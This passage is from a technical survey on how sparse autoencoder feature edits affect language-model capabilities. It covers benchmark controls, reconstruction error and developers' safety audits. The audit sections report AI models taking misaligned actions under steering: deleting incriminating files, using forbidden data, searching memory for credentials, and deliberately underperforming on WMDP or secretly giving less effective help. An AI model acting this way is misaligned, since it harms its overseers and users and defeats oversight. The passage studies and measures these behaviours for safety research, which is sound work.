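The total loss is 5 points. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction accounts for 2.5 of them, and the edit accounts for the other 2.5. Random edits lower the score by 1 point on average, so 1.5 points of the edit's loss are specific to the chosen feature. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed all 5 points to the feature.

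If the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, the first two conditions should give identical answers apart from rounding. The second is still worth running to check the code, because a difference of even half a point between them would mean the software was changing something it should not.

A random control is useful only if the random features resemble the chosen one, so a matched control applies the same edit to features that fire about as often and about as strongly. Removing a feature that never fires on an MMLU question changes nothing, and almost any other ablation would look harmful by comparison. With clamping or additive steering, the experimenter should also make the change to the activation equally long for the chosen and random features. Random features show the effect of pushing along another learned direction, so this control differs slightly from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's,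 which uses random directions.

One random feature is too few for a comparison, because some features affect test scores far more than others. If the experimenter draws 20 at random and changing the chosen feature lowers the score more than changing any of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

The experimenter then repeats the edit at several strengths, including zero, and measures the intended effect at each, because a harmless edit is not useful if it fails to change the target behaviour. The experimenter should choose the best strength on the 1,540 validation questions and report the loss of capability on the test questions. If the same questions are used for both, the chosen strength will tend to look better than it is, since part of its advantage was luck.

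Testing one chosen feature and 20 random ones at nine strengths each produces 189 edited models, and running every question on all of them requires about 2.65 million answers. Adaptive testing, which Stanford CRFM has added to HELM, requires less computation. It estimates each question's difficulty from the past results of many models, then chooses the questions that best measure a new model's ability. It uses a statistical model called the Rasch model, which assumes that the probability of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. This assumption may fail for an edited model. If an edit removes knowledge of chemistry and leaves everything else intact, chemistry questions that are easy for other models become hard for this one, and a single ability score will not show that the loss is limited to chemistry.

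### The EleutherAI evaluation harness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs more than 60 benchmarks, including MMLU. The program has supported steered models since March 2025. To test one, the user selects the model type "steered" and supplies a file that describes the edit, according to the documentation for the May 2026 release (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026). The test then runs as it would for any other model.

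The file can be a table that lists an SAE, a layer, a feature number, a coefficient and an action. The documented example adds feature 30 from an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with a coefficient of 10. The harness loads the SAE through the Sparsify or SAE-Lens library and derives a steering vector from the chosen feature. Adding this vector does not require the SAE to reconstruct the model's activations, so the correct baseline is the original model.

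Users can also supply their own vector, which makes it easy to run random directions as a control. EleutherAI's example of such a vector is random, with 768 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its length is about 28. To compare it with a decoder direction of length one, users would have to scale it to length one first. Otherwise the control would be about 28 times as strong at the same coefficient.

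None of the documented examples inserts an SAE's reconstruction without changing a feature, or edits a feature only where it fires, as Farrell and colleagues did. Experimenters who need these parts of the protocol will probably have to write their own code. The harness does make the other steps easier to repeat, because anyone can rerun a published edit from the same file on the same prompts.

### How large a fall has to be

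A test score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 66% accuracy on MMLU, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points on 171 questions and 0.4 points on all 14,042. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 59% to 73% on the small set and from 65.2% to 66.8% on the full one. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 171, with three questions from each subject, and repeated it under 14 different steering instructions, which gives 2,394 answers per method. These answers carry less information than answers to 2,394 separate questions would, because a question that is hard under one instruction is usually hard under the others.

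Experimenters can measure a change more precisely than either score, because both models answer the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Suppose that after an edit 900 answers turn from right to wrong and 600 turn from wrong to right, out of 14,042. The fall is

(900 − 600) / 14,042 = 2.1 points

and its standard error is

√(900 + 600 − (900 − 600)² / 14,042) / 14,042 = 0.28 points

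The fall is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of 0.57 points, about twice as large. On 171 questions, the same rates would produce about 11 answers that turn wrong and 7 that turn right, a fall of 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.5, which would be consistent with no damage.

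In this example, the edit turned 900 right answers wrong and 600 wrong answers right. Those 1,500 questions are nearly 11% of the test, although accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. An edit that turned 300 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right would lower accuracy by the same amount. The first edit disturbed the model far more, and many of its 600 gains may be luck. Studies should report both the gains and the losses, which take no extra work to collect.

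These standard errors measure only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not how the result would vary with another feature, SAE or layer. Testing one feature on 14,042 questions therefore gives a precise estimate of the loss of capability from that edit, but very little information about the loss from editing features in general.

### Scores that mislead

An edit may make the model favour one answer letter, as happened with C in experiments that strengthen features. If a model scores 66% on questions with each correct letter, and an edit replaces a random tenth of its answers with C, accuracy rises to 69.4% where C is correct and falls to 59.4% elsewhere. Overall accuracy falls to 61.9%, although the model may know as much as before. Comparing the probabilities of the answers does not prevent this bias, since the edit may raise the probability of the token C itself. Counting how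 often the model picks each letter reveals the bias, and repeating the questions with the options reordered shows how much of the lost accuracy it explains.

When a model writes out its answers, the scoring software has to find each answer in the text, usually by looking for a fixed phrase or tag. If 8% of an edited model's answers lack the tag and 66% of the rest are correct, counting missing tags as errors gives a score of 60.7%. Sprejer and colleagues counted them this way, which was reasonable because they found that the untagged answers were mostly incoherent. But with this method, an edit that only made the model omit the tag would look equally damaging. Leaving out untagged answers is no better, because an edited model may become incoherent mainly on hard questions, which would inflate its score. It is safest to report the shares of right, wrong and unreadable answers separately.

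Similarly, a model with a strengthened refusal feature may decline to answer a virology question that it could still answer correctly. This is a loss for a student who wants the answer, but the model still has the knowledge, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters might show no drop. Refusals should therefore be counted separately.

The average MMLU score may barely change even when accuracy in one subject collapses. If accuracy falls from 66% to 26% in a subject with 100 questions, the model loses 40 answers, which lowers the overall score by 0.28 points. That is less than the standard error of a single full-test score. Testing all 57 subjects separately would reveal such a fall, but at the usual 5% level about three subjects would seem to change by chance alone. A subject with 100 questions also has a standard error of 4.7 points, so only large falls stand out.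 When an edit is meant to remove knowledge of biology, lower scores in the biology subjects are part of the intended effect, and capability loss should be measured on the other subjects.

Errors in test software can affect every model at once. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) had a bug that left out the passage from some questions that depended on one, and correcting it in 2026 changed some scores slightly. A bug like this would not necessarily bias a comparison between an edited and an unedited model, since neither would see the passage, but the affected questions could not show whether the edit had damaged the model's ability to use one.

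A multiple-choice test such as MMLU requires only a one-letter answer, while most uses of a language model involve long text, so the test can miss damage that builds up over many tokens. If an edit gave each new token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, the MMLU score would barely change, because 99.9% of one-letter answers would be unaffected, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be. Requiring the model to reason in writing before it answers makes the test better at detecting this damage, but also makes it slower and the answers harder to extract.

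### What other tests add

| Test | What the model does | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Predicts each token of an existing text | Broad harm to language prediction | Loss of a skill that few tokens depend on |
| GSM8K | Solves arithmetic word problems in several steps | Mistakes that build up during reasoning | Loss of factual knowledge |
| Coherence score | Writes text that another model grades | Repetition and broken logic | Fluent but false statements |
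| MMLU-Pro | Chooses among up to ten options | Harm to harder reasoning and knowledge | Harm to long text |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a text. If that average rises from 2.00 to 2.05, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 7.8. Because every token contributes, perplexity can detect small changes in a model from a modest amount of text. It is a less reliable measure of whether those changes matter, because an edit that makes the model favour another style can raise perplexity without harming any ability.

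GSM8K problems take several steps, and each step depends on the ones before. If an edit lowers the accuracy of a single step from 98% to 95%, the chance of completing five steps without a mistake falls from 90% to 77%. Answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice letters, so lucky guesses are rare. The test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error is about 1.3 points at 60% accuracy. Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret unless the original and edited models are compared problem by problem.

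Another language model usually scores coherence. Sprejer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and correctness. Coherence thus accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right, too little for one measure to replace the other. The grading model may also mark down an unusual style that the experimenter intended.

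Steering can have side effects other than loss of capability. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested how steering a model on bias, harmful requests or false statements affects ten other behaviours, including flattery, moral judgment, political views and scientific reasoning. They derived their steering directions from contrasting sets of prompts rather than from SAEs, but the tests would work equally well for SAE edits. For most methods, they first discarded any direction that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This is a sensible, quick check before a long test, but it leaves the most disruptive directions out of their results.

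### How far MMLU still separates models

In Mai and Liang's tests from May 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 82.4%, close to the estimate for experts. Models have since improved so much that MMLU can hardly separate the strongest ones. Stanford's current framework includes MMLU-Pro. LLM Stats' *AI Benchmarks 2026* describes how this version raises the number of options from four to ten. Guessing among ten options scores only 10%, so a score has more room to fall.

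MMLU remains more useful for measuring how much capability an edit removes, because researchers compare two versions of one model, and most of the models are small. Llama 3 8B scored 66.8% in the same tests and Gemma 7B scored 66.1%, far enough from both chance and the maximum for a change in either direction to show. A stronger model's accuracy can still fall from a high starting score, but such a model answers many questions with a wide margin between the right letter and the others. An edit can shrink that margin considerably without changing the answer, so an unchanged score on an easy test is weak evidence that the edit did no harm.

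## What reconstruction costs before any feature is changed

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction makes a language model worse even if nobody edits a feature. If a study edits the reconstruction without adding the reconstruction error back, the capability loss it reports includes this degradation. Most researchers measure the degradation by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation or by how much worse the model predicts text, and few run a benchmark.

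### Explained variance and the rise in loss

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the natural spread of the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0%. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a score of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Because the formula squares distances, if 35% of the variance is missing, the typical length of the error is √0.35, or 59%, of the activation's typical distance from the average.

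The rise in next-token loss measures how much reconstruction worsens the model's predictions. Experimenters run the same text through the model with the original activations x and again with the reconstructions x̂, then subtract the first loss from the second. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats increases perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting level.

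Many papers convert this rise into "loss recovered", which treats the loss with the whole activation set to zero as the worst case. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.2 with the SAE inserted. The SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats, or 98%, although perplexity has risen by 22%. The SAE with 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. They thought the comparison was too easy, so they instead estimated how much pretraining compute (the computation used in the main stage of training) a model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute, and the 10% figure does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

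### Newer figures, and why explained variance misleads

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained fairly small TopK SAEs, with 64 active features per token, at the middle layer of ten open models. They report both explained variance and the rise in loss for nine of the models. The table shows six of them, with the rise in loss converted to perplexity in the last column.

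| Model | Explained variance | Explained variance outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 | 8.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 | 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 | 8.4% |

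Of the nine models, Gemma 2 9B has the lowest explained variance and the smallest rise in loss. Qwen2.5-7B has nearly perfect explained variance but a larger rise in loss than five of the others.

SAEs' reconstruction scores are high because of massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest that appear at a few token positions. Because of them, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost exactly. Delisle and Tan call everything outside that direction the content of the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the content makes up 0.112% of the variance. The SAE fails to reconstruct 33% of the content, but that is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the reported score is 99.96%.

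This problem varies widely across published SAE collections. In Gemma Scope (the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*, for Gemma 2 models) and Llama Scope, the share of variance that the SAEs miss is nearly the same with or without the dominant direction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the typical share missed outside that direction is 2.1 times the overall share. For *Qwen-Scope*, the ratio is 98.8 across all tokens but about 1.03 without the roughly 0.8% of activations that have extremely large norms. The Qwen team removed such activations before training, so inserting a *Qwen-Scope* reconstruction at every token applies the SAE to some activations of a kind it was not trained on.

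Explained variance can still be informative within one family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the SAE while keeping the number of active features fixed, and found that loss rose smoothly with reconstruction error. Comparing explained variance between designs is less reliable. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a design that explains less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, yet preserves the model's predictions better when each layer's SAE receives the original activation. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of generating them from left to right.

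The penalty grows quickly when SAEs replace activations at several layers. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B and measured a total loss of 3.55 nats with three SAEs, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven. A loss of 10 is worse than that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Each later SAE encodes an activation that the earlier ones have already distorted. *ReSAE* avoided this in one test by giving every SAE the undistorted activation. Replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B then raised the loss only from 2.260 to 2.398. The two experiments used different models and SAEs, so the comparison is rough.

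Some of the loss added by inserting an SAE is avoidable. Chen and colleagues added small adjustments to the model's weights, trained to make its output with the SAE inserted match its original output. For Gemma Scope SAEs, this closed 30–55% of the gap in loss and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) recommends briefly fine-tuning the SAE instead. This is better for studying edits, because adapting the model slightly changes the model whose abilities are being measured.

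### Benchmark scores with an unedited SAE

MMLU scores for models with an unedited SAE are scarce. Chen and colleagues ran MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA with an SAE in place. Adapting the model improved its overall performance on these tests, so inserting the SAE had presumably lowered it.

An early experiment suggests that reconstruction degrades a model much more when the test prompt is longer than the passages the SAE was trained on. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) tested SAEs trained on 128-token passages of web text. Reconstructions were reasonable within that length, but beyond it their errors and the model's loss rose sharply, most of all in the early layers. An MMLU prompt with five worked examples is usually several times longer than 128 tokens. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, and Delisle and Tan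 cut theirs at 128, so the losses they report may understate how much reconstruction degrades the model on such a prompt.

Anders and Bloom also tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from Lambada, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. It answered 26.6% correctly without an SAE. Reconstructing an early layer changed accuracy little, while reconstructing a late one lowered it appreciably. The layers ranked differently on Lambada than they did by loss on ordinary web text, which is a reason to run the benchmark rather than infer its results from loss.

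The most severe result comes from a model that also processes images. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, inserted SAEs into LLaVA-NeXT 7B and gave it three sets of questions about pictures. Reconstructing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Reconstructing all tokens lowered it almost to chance and left the model unable to give a coherent response. The same SAEs had done fairly well on loss recovered. Rajaram and colleagues blame the training data, which was mostly image captions with simple instructions, whereas the test used complex multiple-choice questions. The SAEs also had only about five active features per token, compared with 50 or more in most of the SAEs above, which may have contributed.

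### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE reconstruction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. For each activation x in GPT-2 small, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction x̂, then replaced x with a random point at the same distance. Replacing x with x̂ changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with the random point, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so a build-up of errors across the text could not explain it. This suggested that SAEs systematically miss things the model uses.

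*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that changed the interpretation of this gap, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim. Instead of using a purely random direction for the baseline error, they moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, and the gap disappeared. A likely reason is that a purely random direction is spread evenly over all dimensions, including many in which real activations hardly vary and to which later layers barely respond. Reconstruction errors, like almost any difference between real activations, lie more in the directions that the model uses.

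Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a push along a random direction as a control for feature edits. This control is probably lenient, since a feature can look unusually harmful beside it merely because the model uses that feature's direction. Randomly chosen features, or differences between real activations, make a fairer comparison.

### What the error contains

Discarding an SAE's reconstruction error may remove useful information, because the error does not appear to be only noise. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector from the original activation with a single fixed matrix, using hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The matrix accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. They suggest that this predictable part includes features the SAE has not yet learned, and they ruled out shrinkage as the main explanation.

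The unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size at the middle layers as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features did not change, so larger SAEs may not get rid of it. Gao and colleagues had already found that a curve with a fixed minimum error fitted their results better than one that falls towards zero. New SAEs reconstructed the unpredictable part less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

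*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines what the error does when Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girl". The experimenters replaced the error at the last token with its average in all but the final two layers. This reduced the score to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every component averaged. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the score to roughly 0.8. The errors in earlier layers apparently carry information that the model needs to compute those features.

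The reconstruction errors must have contained information about the subject, because when the experimenters swapped in errors from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb. Removing the errors may also have done harm by giving later layers an unfamiliar input that made them malfunction. It is less clear how much the errors matter at any one layer, since removing them from a few adjacent early or middle layers did far less harm.

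### Massive activations and the results of ablation

Massive activations can also make a feature look important when it is not. Delisle and Tan removed features one at a time from their SAEs and ranked them by how much the loss rose. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. If the top-ranked features represented things the model relies on, one would expect them to have counterparts more often than random features do.

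Their explanation is that a TopK SAE often represents the dominant direction with several features that point partly along it. Suppose the SAE represents the activation (6, 0) with two features, whose directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5. They sum to (6, 0) because their second components cancel. Ablating the second feature leaves (3, 4), which has a large component in a direction where the original activation had none. Adding back the reconstruction error would not help, because the edit subtracts the same vector either way.

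In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. In GPT-2, removing one of the top 50 features raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average, more than inserting the entire SAE did. When they excluded features noticeably aligned with the dominant direction, the average increase for the new top 50 was 0.013 nats.

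The excluded features were also of little use for controlling a model's output. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 top-ranked features. They never succeeded with the original ranking, but after the exclusion they succeeded in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

When ablating a TopK or JumpReLU feature does large damage, the edit may therefore have broken a cancellation between features. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the feature's direction with the dominant direction. The problem did not appear in the two Gemma 2 models, which many studies of feature removal use. It was also absent from ReLU SAEs, because their penalty on activity discourages features from cancelling one another.

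### What restoring the error fixes

If a study doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, reconstruction alone can account for much, possibly all, of the capability loss it measures. At the middle layers in the table, the better SAEs raise perplexity by about 8% with no edit at all. The effect can be much larger on long prompts or when SAEs are used at several layers at once. There is no standard amount to subtract, because the effect varies with the model, the layer, the SAE and the text.

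Adding the reconstruction error back removes this penalty completely, even at many layers at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model with SAEs inserted after all 26 layers gives the same outputs as the original model when the error is added back at each layer.

The drawback of keeping the SAE's reconstruction error is that everything the SAE failed to capture stays in the model, including any part of the concept that the experimenter wanted to remove. In the verb experiment, ablating every feature for a plural subject at one layer could leave the same information in the error, and later layers could rebuild the features from it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. In unlearning, dangerous knowledge may survive the ablation.

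An experimenter can look for such remnants by ablating the feature in both x and x̂ and measuring the effect of each ablation. If the effect is much larger in x̂, the error was probably carrying the same information as the feature. Permanently leaving out the error would remove the remnant, but it would also remove everything else the SAE missed.

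## Public demonstrations and developers' audits of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published feature edits to their own commercial models since 2024, as demonstrations and as part of safety research. Many of the edits changed the model's behaviour as the feature's label suggested. The companies mostly checked whether the output was still readable, and rarely whether the model had lost knowledge or skill.

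### Edits to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues edited the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was offering to customers in May 2024. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

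The effects of three edits to programming features are easier to judge, because each program has only one correct output:

| Feature and clamp | Program | Correct output | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code error, 3 times its maximum | Adds 1 and 2 | 3 | An error message |
| Code error, −5 times its maximum | Adds 1 and 2, but misspells a variable | An error message | 3 |
| Addition, 5 times its maximum | Multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3 |

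The false error message stated that Python could not add two integers and cited an invented file path containing a real person's name. When the team clamped the addition feature, the model wrote that the function returned the sum of its inputs, although the code multiplied them. In a variant of the misspelling test, the team ended the prompt as if a new line of code were about to begin, and the edited model rewrote the function without the mistake. They describe this result as delicate because it depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

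These examples are good evidence that the features influence a large model's behavior, especially since the bridge and transport features were inactive on the prompts until the team strengthened them.

The examples show little about how much an edit reduces the model's capabilities. All three programming edits made the model wrong about what a program would print, but that was the intended effect. Even the edit that made the model ignore a misspelling would be harmful to someone who wanted help finding bugs. The team published selected outputs rather than tests of whether the model could still subtract, translate or answer medical questions with the addition feature clamped. Later that year, Anthropic reported benchmark scores for edited versions of the model in its study of 29 features.

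### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature strengthened. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user with $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking the model for pet pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour.

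Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, unlike prompting the model to pretend to be a bridge or fine-tuning it on new data. The description fits the edit, which changed one feature, but not its effect on behaviour, because the bridge appeared in answers to most questions, whatever their subject. Anthropic warned users of unexpected and even "jarring" behaviour.

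This side effect might barely change the model's MMLU score, because MMLU answers are single letters. The amusing answers show that the model could still write fluently and respond to a request, but not whether it had become worse at mathematics or law.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, compared feature activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.

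They tested each of these features by additive steering at every token, at 0.4 times the typical activation size. For the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They then kept the ten most effective features.

The most effective feature, which the team named "toxic persona", fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the models that fine-tuning had made malicious.

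The 10% limit restricts only one kind of damage, incoherence. A grading model marked an answer as incoherent if much of it was ungrammatical or made no sense, but not for one or two mistakes. A fluent but false statement would therefore pass. Wang and colleagues also sampled new answers to replace incoherent ones, so their misalignment scores describe only coherent answers. The limit does make comparisons between features fairer, since the same limit applies to each.

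On a wider set of questions, they also found that strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors, but this does not prove that the model lost knowledge, because a sarcastic answer can be false on purpose.

The team also measured how well the steered model predicted existing text. Strengthening the toxic persona feature lowered the loss on all datasets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all datasets of correct advice. General damage would probably have raised the loss on both. The edit seems mainly to have shifted the model's predictions toward incorrect advice, although this shift could mask some loss of ability.

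*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same 10% limit to the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. It also strengthens features in well-behaved models and weakens them in misaligned ones.

### Edits in safety audits

A system card is a report that a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses feature edits to examine evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, the model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of them it said that it might be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it did not suspect a test.

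The auditors chose ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They added four contrastive vectors, each made by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a prompt with a contrasting meaning. They steered against each feature or vector at every token. All 14 edits reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. As a control, the auditors steered the model equally far along ten random SAE features, which produced no misaligned actions.

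The effect depended heavily on the test. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent (only one or a few cases) in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. Without any edit, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios.

Anthropic adjusted the steering strengths by hand to get a visible effect without obvious degradation, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. Conversations with many turns required weaker edits than single responses, which is consistent with small errors building up over a long text. Anthropic included no benchmark scores for the edited versions in the card, and called for more systematic ways to assess degradation.

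This gap makes the main result harder to interpret. In one scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud about whether it should. Unedited Claude rarely misbehaves without such reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may simply have weakened its reasoning. In the second case, the misbehaviour may have had little to do with evaluation awareness. In another transcript, the edited model used forbidden data while stating that this broke the rules, so it had at least understood them.

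The random control shows that a push of that size is not enough to cause misaligned actions, but the chosen features may still have damaged reasoning more than the random ones did. Several of the chosen features were strongly active in these scenarios, so the model may have been relying on them. Running a reasoning benchmark on both groups would help show whether damaged reasoning explains the misaligned actions.

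A later audit found that strengthening a feature made a model refuse its task, a failure that a coherence check would miss. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that needed credentials to finish a programming task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. The auditors resampled the model's behaviour with this feature weakened or strengthened. Weakening it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

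These refusals began well below the strengths that made the output incoherent. On a coding benchmark they would count as failures, even though the model could still program. In some other settings, misaligned actions became more common with moderate strengthening but rarer with greater strengthening. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the larger effect at high strengths. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore misjudge what the feature does.

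Anthropic tested evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview by steering with contrastive vectors, not SAE features. It set the steering strength at about a tenth of the typical activation's length, roughly the highest it could use while keeping garbled output negligible. According to the same system card, Anthropic used SAE features extensively for monitoring. It flagged training transcripts in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually active, then reviewed the most worrying groups. This monitoring doesn't change the activations, so it doesn't reduce the model's capabilities.

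Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable audit that edits SAE features in Gemini, its commercial model.

### Lowering a model's ability on purpose, and restoring it

Developers may also steer a model because they want it to perform worse. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Claude Fable 5 initially gave less effective help with prompts about building highly capable AI, without telling users. Its system card listed steering vectors, prompt changes and light fine-tuning as possible methods, though the vectors may not have come from an SAE. Anthropic has since modified the restriction. An audit of such a restriction would need to measure any loss of capability on subjects the developer did not mean to restrict.

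A small experiment with Llama 3.3 70B tried the reverse, using feature edits to restore ability that the model was holding back. The experimenters used an SAE for layer 50 from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Auto Steer tool. Their test consisted of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The model scored 58.6% with a normal system prompt and 15.6% with one that told it to underperform. They then steered with 15 hand-picked features, at two strengths in each direction, and calculated how much of the lost score came back:

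recovery = (steered score − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Some features related to evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance recovered about as much of the score as features for expertise and truthfulness did, and more than most unrelated features did. However, a feature for Japanese emoticons also raised the score, and some features for accuracy and best performance had no significant effect. Telling the model in the prompt that it was not in a test also raised the score.

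The starting score may explain part of this odd pattern. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, well above the model's starting 15.6%. To score so low, the model must often have recognised the right answer and avoided it. An edit that stopped this avoidance but left the model guessing would raise the score to 25%, a "recovery" of 22%, without restoring any knowledge. The experimenters also excluded refusals and gibberish from the calculation, and excluding the gibberish affected the results. Only a recovery well above 22%, with gibberish counted and random features as a control, would be good evidence that an edit had restored the hidden ability.

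## Experiments that strengthen features

Strengthening a feature slightly tends to lower a model's benchmark scores only a little, but strengthening it a lot makes them collapse. The strength at which the collapse begins varies widely between experiments. In the most thorough of them, the settings that changed the target behaviour most also seriously damaged the model's capabilities.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

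In October 2024, Anthropic followed its demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet with a study of how such edits affect the model's capabilities. The team chose 29 features from the largest of the model's three SAEs. Most concern social bias or politics, such as sexist beliefs, racism and opposition to abortion, but the list in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) also includes refusal, agreement and Asian food. The team applied each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20, a range it chose arbitrarily, and tested every edited model on MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers.

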